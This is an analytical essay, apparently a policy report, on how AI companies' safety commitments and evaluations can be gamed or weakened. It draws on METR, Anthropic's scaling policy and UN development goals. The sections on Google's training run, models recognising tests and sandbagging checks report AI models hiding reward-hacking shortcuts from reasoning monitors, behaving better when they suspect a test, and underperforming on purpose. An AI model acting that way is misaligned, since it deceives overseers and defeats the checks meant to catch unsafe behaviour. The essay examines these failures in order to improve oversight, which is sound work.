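METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that companies have given METR access and free tokens, units of AI use that customers normally pay for. Anthropic also invited METR to do the November assessment. The table compares this arrangement with the two in Gujarat.

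| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who checks the auditor? | No random checks | Technicians who repeat readings | No one with the same access |

Gyges considers METR too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges traces some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

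This last objection would apply even to evaluators with no such ties. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more reviews of a company, each worth 1 unit to the public. Including a damning finding in the current review would make it worth 2 units more, but has a 30 per cent chance of ending the evaluator's access. The expected loss from future reviews is 3 units, which is more than the gain, so an evaluator who cared only about the public might still soften the finding.

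METR's record is some evidence that it has not given in to this pressure. It rejected the evidence in the February report and disclosed the extent of the redactions in November. Its finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and many investors like fast progress. METR's finding of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring is more reassuring, since few companies would want those published.

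A law could remove much of the pressure by paying evaluators from a levy on all large developers and letting a public body appoint them. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Such an agreement could, for example, guarantee access for two years and let the evaluator publish the reason if the company ended it early. In the example above, if the agreement cut the chance of losing access from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, publishing the damning finding would reduce the evaluator's expected future work by only 1 unit, and the evaluator would have good reason to publish it.

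## Tests that stop measuring safety

Even an honest evaluator with full access can report a misleading score, because a test that worked well on last year's models may not work on this year's. The score can stay high, or even improve, while the test becomes a worse measure of safety.

### When every model gets full marks

A test saturates when models do so well on it that their scores barely differ. Suppose a company sends its model 500 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, that result rules out only a failure rate above about 0.6 per cent. If users send a million such requests a month, the model might still answer up to 6,000 of them. A rival's model a hundred times safer would probably get the same perfect score.

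Tests of ability saturate too, and METR's "time horizon" is the best-known example. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these human times measure how hard a task is, and models typically finish several times faster than people.

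A simple curve of the kind METR uses gives a model with a horizon of *h* hours a chance of

*h* / (*h* + *t*)

of completing a task that takes people *t* hours. The table applies it to two invented models, one with twice the horizon of the other.

| Length of each task | Successes in 100 tasks, 20-hour horizon | Successes in 100 tasks, 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95 | 98 |
| 8 hours | 71 | 83 |
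| 40 hours | 33 | 50 |

On one-hour tasks, luck could easily hide the difference between these models. Evaluators therefore need long tasks, but paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, had timed people on only five of them, and used estimates for the rest.

On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. More than six months later, on 20 November, it published results from a set with much longer tasks. Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described models' abilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

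Some of the new tasks require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. AI can still improve a lot on tasks like this, but people have to grade the work, which takes time. The models' failure also suggests that AI can't yet do much to replace tests that have become too easy for it.

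Apart from saturation, time horizons are uncertain because they depend on how fast the people METR timed were. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that if those people were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37. The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A commitment that takes effect when horizons start doubling faster would therefore be safer than one that takes effect at 20 hours. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time too.

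### When to retire a test

A commitment could state in advance when a test will stop counting. A retirement date is easy to check but hard to choose. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, revisits the employee's 14 January forecasts for 2026. By the following month, the forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. A retirement date based on them would probably have kept a test in use after it had stopped being informative. It would be safer to retire a test on a fixed date or when any model scores above, say, 90 per cent, whichever comes first.

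Retiring a test can also leave a gap. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. On one test, it sped up computer code 427-fold, against a threshold of 300. Anthropic expected to drop these tests and relied mainly on the staff survey that METR later criticised.

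The survey asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it could, although five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. They may well have been right to change their answers. But if a company questions only the alarming answers, its survey results will tend to be reassuring.

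A better rule would let a company retire a test only after running both the old test and its replacement on the same model, so that readers could connect the two sets of results. If no replacement existed, the company would have to treat the danger as unresolved and add safeguards. This would give the company a reason to insist that its old test still worked, so an outsider should decide whether it does. The rule also wouldn't speed up the development of good tests, and METR needed months to produce longer tasks.

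### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also improve just because a model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens. The title refers to presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one number, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if two rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

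| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
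| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

The tests of general ability correlated with each other at only 68 per cent on average, so the first four safety tests were hardly distinct from tests of general ability. QuALITY is on the list because researchers used it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

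A test's formula can matter as much as its topic. One test of whether a model expresses the right amount of uncertainty scores its stated probabilities by their squared error. Across language models, this score had a 96 per cent correlation with accuracy, because a model that gets more answers right usually scores better even if its confidence is no better calibrated. Another formula compares a model's confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20 per cent.

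An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high, since users are better off if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods. But the company may have done no safety work to achieve this, just as a government may meet a poverty target because of growth that was already under way. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one. With only 26 models, luck could explain a correlation as small as the one for Discrim-Eval.

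A company could instead promise to beat the safety score that its model's general ability predicts. Suppose that, across existing models, a safety score rises 2 points for every point of general ability. If a new model gains 5 points of ability and 12 points of safety, ability accounts for 10 of the 12, and the company can claim credit for the other 2.

The company could still choose comparison models that make its results look better. The developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety work. Real safety gains would then appear to come from capability, and a company that worked as hard on safety as its rivals would get no credit. The correlations from 2024 may no longer hold, so a company would need to calculate new ones for current models.

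### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets its reward in training by a shortcut, for example by altering the checks on a program so that faulty code passes.

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the first two rows of the table, 100 is the level at the start of training.

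| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts, as measured by these words, fell by 61 per cent, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent. If the shortcuts themselves rose as much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

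Suppose Google had promised to halve the discussion of shortcuts in its models' reasoning. It would have beaten the target with a model that cheated more often and left less evidence. The promise would have seemed sensible at first, because the model originally mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts in its reasoning. Penalizing those mentions made the reasoning a worse measure of cheating, because it rewarded the model for leaving them out.

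Such mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But Google analysed only a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Other companies could make this a public commitment by listing the measures they will keep out of training and reporting any accidental breach. An auditor could check the training code. Google discovered the problem because it also looked for shortcuts in the finished solutions, so a commitment should require a second measure of this kind.

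A company can still make a measure less reliable without using it in training. If it trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning shows the fewest problems, it may just have chosen the version that mentions its shortcuts least often. A stricter commitment would also cover how the company chooses between versions.

Written reasoning can become less informative even without any such pressure. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is still better at this than any current model, so the skill doesn't seem to follow general ability as closely as TruthfulQA scores did. Nobody knew this when Google released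 the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Questions that developers have not seen

Developers can also train towards a test without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning projects. AI companies already train heavily on such work because customers want it. Each extra success adds about 7 percentage points to the score for that range, so a model could gain a lot on METR's chart without becoming much better at other long projects.

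Secret questions make a test harder to game. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when another company hosts a model, METR requires that company not to retain any data from those tasks. A commitment could require a developer to publish its model's score on a familiar test beside the score an outside evaluator measures on new questions of the same kind. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous requests on a public list but only 90 per cent of new ones, it answers 10 per cent of the new requests, ten times the rate the public score implies.

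Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on those exact questions, but not on thousands of similar ones. It also stops critics from checking the questions for mistakes. An evaluator could publish the questions when it retires the test, but by then a company may have relied on a faulty score for a year. A developer that tests its model on its own computers can usually see the questions, so each set may stay secret only until its first use.

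### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than the previous version but could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often but was better at recognising them when asked. A pledge to reduce such mentions would therefore have looked fulfilled even though the model could still recognise tests.

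The word "often" covers a wide range. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test is

*m* / (1 − *q*)

With a measured rate of 0.1 per cent, the real rate could be very different:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Real rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
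| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

Anthropic tried to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by weakening the signals inside Opus 4.6 associated with that recognition. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, and its behaviour changed little on other tests. This suggests recognition wasn't distorting the results much. But the technique seems to have reduced the model's mentions of tests more than its silent recognition of them, as thezvi notes, so the experiment may have understated the problem. It may also have overstated it, because the model might use the same suspicion to spot misuse by real users.

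Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thinks models predictably recognise tests that share the same wording and structure. If so, testers could make tests harder to spot by building them from real conversations, with users' permission. This would work best for testing everyday behaviour, because real conversations rarely give a model a chance to cause a catastrophe. Testers have to invent those situations, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

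A commitment could also require evaluators to state how confident they are that a test is still informative, and why. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests reading each time horizon together with charts that help show whether it measures what it should. For example, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

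METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, but the Google case shows how training can remove such signs.

Evaluators must also be free to report that they do not know. The UK institute had only three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model mentioned tests so often. A company that had promised only to arrange outside testing could count both as successes, so the promise should include enough time for testers to reach a conclusion.

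People might also exaggerate their stated confidence. To check it, a separate team could secretly train some models to misbehave and see how many the evaluators catch. If they caught six out of ten, a claim to be 95 per cent sure of catching a dangerous model would be hard to believe. But these models, like flaws planted for red-teamers, may be easier to catch than models that are actually dangerous.

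## Missing, revising and dropping a commitment

Tests become outdated, so a company that never changed its commitments would end up measuring the wrong things. But a company can also change a commitment because it is about to break it. Outsiders therefore need to distinguish four events, which the table illustrates using a promise of 1,000 hours of red-teaming before every release.

| Event | What the company does | What the public loses |
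|---|---|---|
| Miss | Works 700 hours and reports 700 | 300 hours of testing, once |
| Correction | Replaces hours with a measure that follows the risk more closely | Easy comparison with earlier models |
| Weaker demand | Cuts the promise to 500 hours | Up to 500 hours of testing on every later model |
| Abandonment | Withdraws the promise | Any number to check |

An admitted miss is often the least worrying of these, because the standard survives and everyone can see the gap.

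A single change can both correct a commitment and weaken it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed and poorer tests. That is plausible, and the company kept a separate rule requiring new tests after a large jump in a model's abilities. But smaller improvements can now build up for twice as long before anyone checks them. The explanation would have been more convincing if Anthropic had proposed the change before it missed the deadline.

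### What the UN deleted and what it postponed

The UN lets statisticians propose new indicators for measuring progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, but only governments can change the targets.

In March 2020 the UN Statistical Commission approved 36 major changes to the indicators. It replaced 14, revised 8, added 8 and deleted 6, which left 231. Some of the changes were clear corrections. For example, the goal on climate change had no indicator for a country's total greenhouse gas emissions until this review added one.

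The deletions are harder to judge. The expert group considered deleting an indicator when work on a method had stalled. It deleted one on aid to the poorest countries for sustainable buildings made from local materials and found no suitable replacement, so the target stayed in the text without an indicator. Deletions like this also helped to empty Tier III, the group's category for indicators without an agreed method. However, the group published the gap and asked statisticians to propose a replacement for the next review, in 2025.

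Governments set a 2020 deadline for 21 of the 169 targets, and they missed most of the prominent ones. One missed target was to halve deaths and injuries from road accidents. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the roads in 2021, only 5 per cent fewer than in 2010. In August 2020 the UN General Assembly set the same goal again for 2030. Another was to protect 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas. Countries had protected less than 8 per cent by the deadline, and in 2022 they agreed to protect 30 per cent by 2030.

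The new ocean target is three times as demanding as the one governments had just missed. That could reflect ambition, but it is easy to promise more if nothing happens to those who fall short. The new target would be more credible if governments had explained why they missed the first one and what they would do differently.

The United States openly abandoned the SDGs ten years after adopting them. In March 2025 its representative told the General Assembly that the country "rejects and denounces" the goals, and the UN had no penalty to impose.

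The goals may not have constrained governments much in the first place. Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals*, reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and early 2021. They found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and organisations talked about development, and had rarely changed laws or spending. Five years is a short time to pass laws and reform budgets, so the review may have missed slower effects. But its findings are consistent with Manning's earlier judgement that the Millennium Development Goals had changed political talk more than spending.

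### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, promised to pause training or delay releases whenever the company's ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. If a test gave a warning and the next level of safeguards was not ready, the company had to stop training and analyse the danger. If a model had already reached the level that required those safeguards, the company had to lock down the model's weights immediately and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

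The framework contained an escape clause from the start, and the company later widened it.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Use interim protections, and pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
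| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | None needed |

Anthropic explained in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that, under the wider clause, it might lower its safeguards because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic also made smaller changes as stricter rules came closer. It had promised to define the tests for each new level before training models that reached the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not depend much on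 a few employees who might steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, replaced the general duty to pause with regular risk reports and public goals that the company grades itself on. Two duties to delay remain, both for models that can dramatically speed up research. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. The other applies if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Otherwise, the company decides for itself whether to delay. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause, and by July the company had written into the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

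### Why Anthropic dropped it

The main justification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused falls behind and becomes less able to do useful safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally understood the later safety levels to require protecting models from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could plausibly reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

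The ASL-3 rules had pushed many departments to work together urgently on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have protected its models as well without those rules. The next level seemed so distant and abstract that staff lost this urgency, which was the opposite of what the policy's designers had wanted.

Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because declaring otherwise would have forced a damaging pause. Company insiders rarely admit to such pressure, and his account is the most direct evidence that a severe consequence can distort a company's judgement of its own models. But it comes from one person, who wanted the policy changed and does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

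The collective action argument is strong if rivals are close behind and careless. But some rival will nearly always be less careful, so a company could use the argument to justify almost any retreat. The argument also depends on a pause not persuading anyone else. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. Karnofsky thinks most people would have seen it as a false alarm, because the evidence of danger is still ambiguous.

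Anthropic dropped the duty to pause, but paused anyway nine months later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company's shares jumped on the news and that it had faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

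Investors therefore did not treat a short pause as a disaster, although a day's trading is weak evidence and a pause of several years would cost far more. The episode also weakens the argument that companies pause only when a rule forces them to. But no rule required this pause, so Anthropic could have carried on without breaking a promise, and no rule determines when the pause should end.

### Was it a broken promise?

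Many people had relied on the original wording. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Another commenter writes that people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. A third objection is that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

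Karnofsky replies that such policies were always meant to include escape clauses, and that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a lot. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

The escape clauses are a weaker defence than they first appear, because Anthropic did not use one. Its 2026 policy describes the danger of pausing alone while careless rivals race ahead, then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic removed the rule before it met the conditions for an exception. However, the first version of the policy allowed the board to approve changes after consulting an outside trust, as long as the company published them before they took effect. Many people outside the company, and apparently some inside it, had not understood how much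 the policy could change.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, responded that the policy had always been empty. A LessWrong reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had made that prediction in advance. Others did make one. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

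The policy led to the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic has kept, so calling it "empty" goes too far. But Anthropic abandoned the duty to pause, which had never stopped it from training a model.

Williams and Freund have mixed views. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they expect dropping the duty to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not follow, while it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

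They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused, which they thought unlikely, or used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. The new risk reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any customer sees them. But they think Anthropic could have made more commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, without waiting for its rivals.

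### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic's new goals carry no penalty for missing them, but the company promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet that goal. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure. He compares the goals to a runner's personal best, because a runner will probably finish a race faster by trying to beat that than by trying to beat the world record.

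The goal of matching or beating the bug bounty at red-teaming is an early example. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties the company had run between April and September, and marked the goal completed on 6 October.

The company did well to publish a deadline and its confidence in advance, name a comparison that it did not fully control, and keep the original wording online after removing the goal from its current list. That wording lets readers see one possible gap. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the announcement describes a comparison using the biological ones. The chemical filters may work in much the same way, but an outside grader would probably have asked about them.

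Other goals were much easier to meet. By April, Anthropic had completed a goal to launch research projects on ambitious forms of security. Launching a project doesn't by itself make anything more secure. Anthropic corrected this by replacing the goal with more detailed and demanding ones for the projects.

### Four companies retreat

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

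Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend partly on the institute's own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several graders share its concerns. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another gives them credit for answering the institute's survey.

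The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. It does not prove that Anthropic caused the others to weaken their pledges. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but all four face the same competition and might have weakened their pledges anyway.

Companies can also leave a rule in place and decide that it does not apply. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases found by the Midas Project, a group that monitors such promises. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not cover coding models. A later xAI model lied 49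 per cent of the time, just under the limit.

OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026 that it had rated "High" for cyberattack ability. The company's framework appeared to require extra protections against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that these protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics found the wording unambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

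### What the law adds

Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | Main addition | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict sales and fine developers | August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
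| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

Some of these penalties are tiny for the companies involved. Gallagher gives the maximum under SB 53 as $1 million per violation, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same maximum for a first violation in New York. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. The Next Web (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, reports it as 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $600 million for the same company.

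A small fine can still matter, because a public finding that a company broke the law may drive away customers or staff. The laws also make it harder for a company to drop its framework quietly. Under SB 53, a company can still make a material change to its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Audits are the most promising addition. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor could have examined xAI's decision that its coding model was exempt. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors judge the framework itself or only whether the company followed it.

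### A reward for promising less

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks penalizes them for doing less than they promised, so a company can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by promising less.

Larger fines give a company more reason to keep its safety promises, but also more reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. Suppose a company makes 20 detailed promises and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect one breach a year. If it replaces them with four vague promises, each with a 1 per cent chance of a clear breach, it should expect one breach every 25 years. With a fine of $1 million per breach, the switch would save the company an average of $960,000 a year. With a fine of $600 million, it would save $576 million a year.

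Anthropic's case is some evidence that this happens. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework.

Keeping two documents has a benefit too. If every ambitious goal carried legal risk, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against publishing goals such as the one on red-teaming. A modest legal minimum with a more ambitious voluntary policy could be better than one cautious document. But the minimum has to require something meaningful, and the company should not set it.

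In the United States, a specialist non-profit board writes the accounting rules that companies are audited against, and a federal regulator supervises the board. Gallagher recommends a similar arrangement for AI, because legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed standards and companies have an interest in weak ones. However, accountants had decades to develop their rules, while an AI standard could be out of date within a year.

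### Too little pressure or too much

People can ignore a target if nothing happens when they miss it, as governments have ignored many of the SDG targets. But severe consequences for missing it give them a strong reason to manipulate the number, as some governments did when GAVI paid them for each vaccinated child.

The earlier example of an honest and a hollow company shows how the two problems are related. Doing the real safety work costs a company 100. Hollow compliance costs 25, plus the risk of a penalty of 500 if an auditor detects it. The company can also do nothing and admit that it missed the target. It chooses whichever option costs least.

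| Cost of admitting a miss | Weak audit (10% chance of detection) | Strong audit (50% chance of detection) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Admits the miss | Admits the miss |
| 90 | Complies hollowly | Admits the miss |
| 150 | Complies hollowly | Does the work |

With a weak audit, hollow compliance costs the company 75, so raising the cost of admitting a miss from 10 to 90 only leads it to hide a miss it would otherwise have admitted. With a strong audit, hollow compliance costs 275, and the company does the work once admitting a miss costs more than 100. Heavy consequences are therefore useful only where someone can detect hollow compliance. Where nobody can, a mild consequence at least keeps the company's reports honest.

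The table also assumes that the company can do the work. If Karnofsky is right, no amount of money could get Anthropic security against the most capable governments within two years. A company in that position can admit that it will miss the target, comply hollowly or drop the promise. Because it can't meet the target, a harsher penalty for a miss mostly encourages it to choose one of the other two.

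## Writing a commitment that is hard to meet in name only

A company can word its promises carefully so that hollow compliance takes more effort and a modest penalty is enough to deter it. This is useful because a company can rarely choose how strict its regulators will be.

### Which of the UN's criteria suit AI

The UN wanted its Millennium Development Goals to be simple, measurable and focused on outcomes. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues concluded from eleven case studies that these criteria suited a campaign for political support. But governments and donors also used the short list of goals to plan and to allocate money, and it left out too much for that. They argue that the right criteria for a number depend on how people will use it.

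People will use an AI commitment mainly to hold a company to account. The judgements in the table are inferences from the development goals.

| Criterion | Does it suit AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Partly | People remember a short promise, but closing loopholes takes words |
| Uses existing data | No | The newest dangers have the least data |
| Measures outcomes only | No | Nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened |
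| Realistic | Yes | A company can meet an impossible target only hollowly |
| Measured often | Yes | Companies replace their models within months |
| Others can repeat the measurement | Mostly | Some test questions have to stay secret |
| Hard to satisfy perversely | Yes | Companies under pressure will look for loopholes |

Relying on existing data did the most damage to the Millennium Development Goals. Officials left out "decent work" because it was too vague and democratic governance because they could not measure it. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues object that the data may be missing because governments had already neglected the issue, and that setting a goal could have prompted someone to collect the data. The problem is worse for AI, because a developer can create a gap in the data by not running a test.

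For accountability, Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also want figures that people can break down by group. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in English but only 70 per cent in Welsh. If one request in twenty is in Welsh, the average is still almost 98 per cent, so anyone who sees only the average will miss the problem.

The UN's statisticians learned that a long list of indicators is a burden. IAEG-SDGs suggest that future frameworks could have a small core set of high-value indicators and more detailed sets for particular subjects. An AI company could do the same. If it has $1 million a year for auditing, it can spend $200,000 checking each of five promises or $10,000 checking each of a hundred. Staff might neglect everything outside the core, so the company should still report on every major risk, and the auditor could examine a few of the other measures each year, chosen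 at random.

### A template

Each field in this template addresses a way in which earlier commitments went wrong.

| Field | What the company writes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk claim | Which danger should be low, and for whom | Nobody can tell whether compliance was hollow |
| Indicator | The number that decides whether it kept the promise | People argue about what counts |
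| Paired indicator | A number that would get worse if the company gamed the indicator | Gaming looks like success |
| Baseline and denominator | The starting point and the total | The company takes credit for old progress or a shrinking total |
| Measurer | Who does the counting and who pays them | The company marks its own work |
| Random checks | How many results someone will repeat without warning | Cheating carries little risk |
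| Decision affected | What the company will do after a bad result | The tests change nothing |
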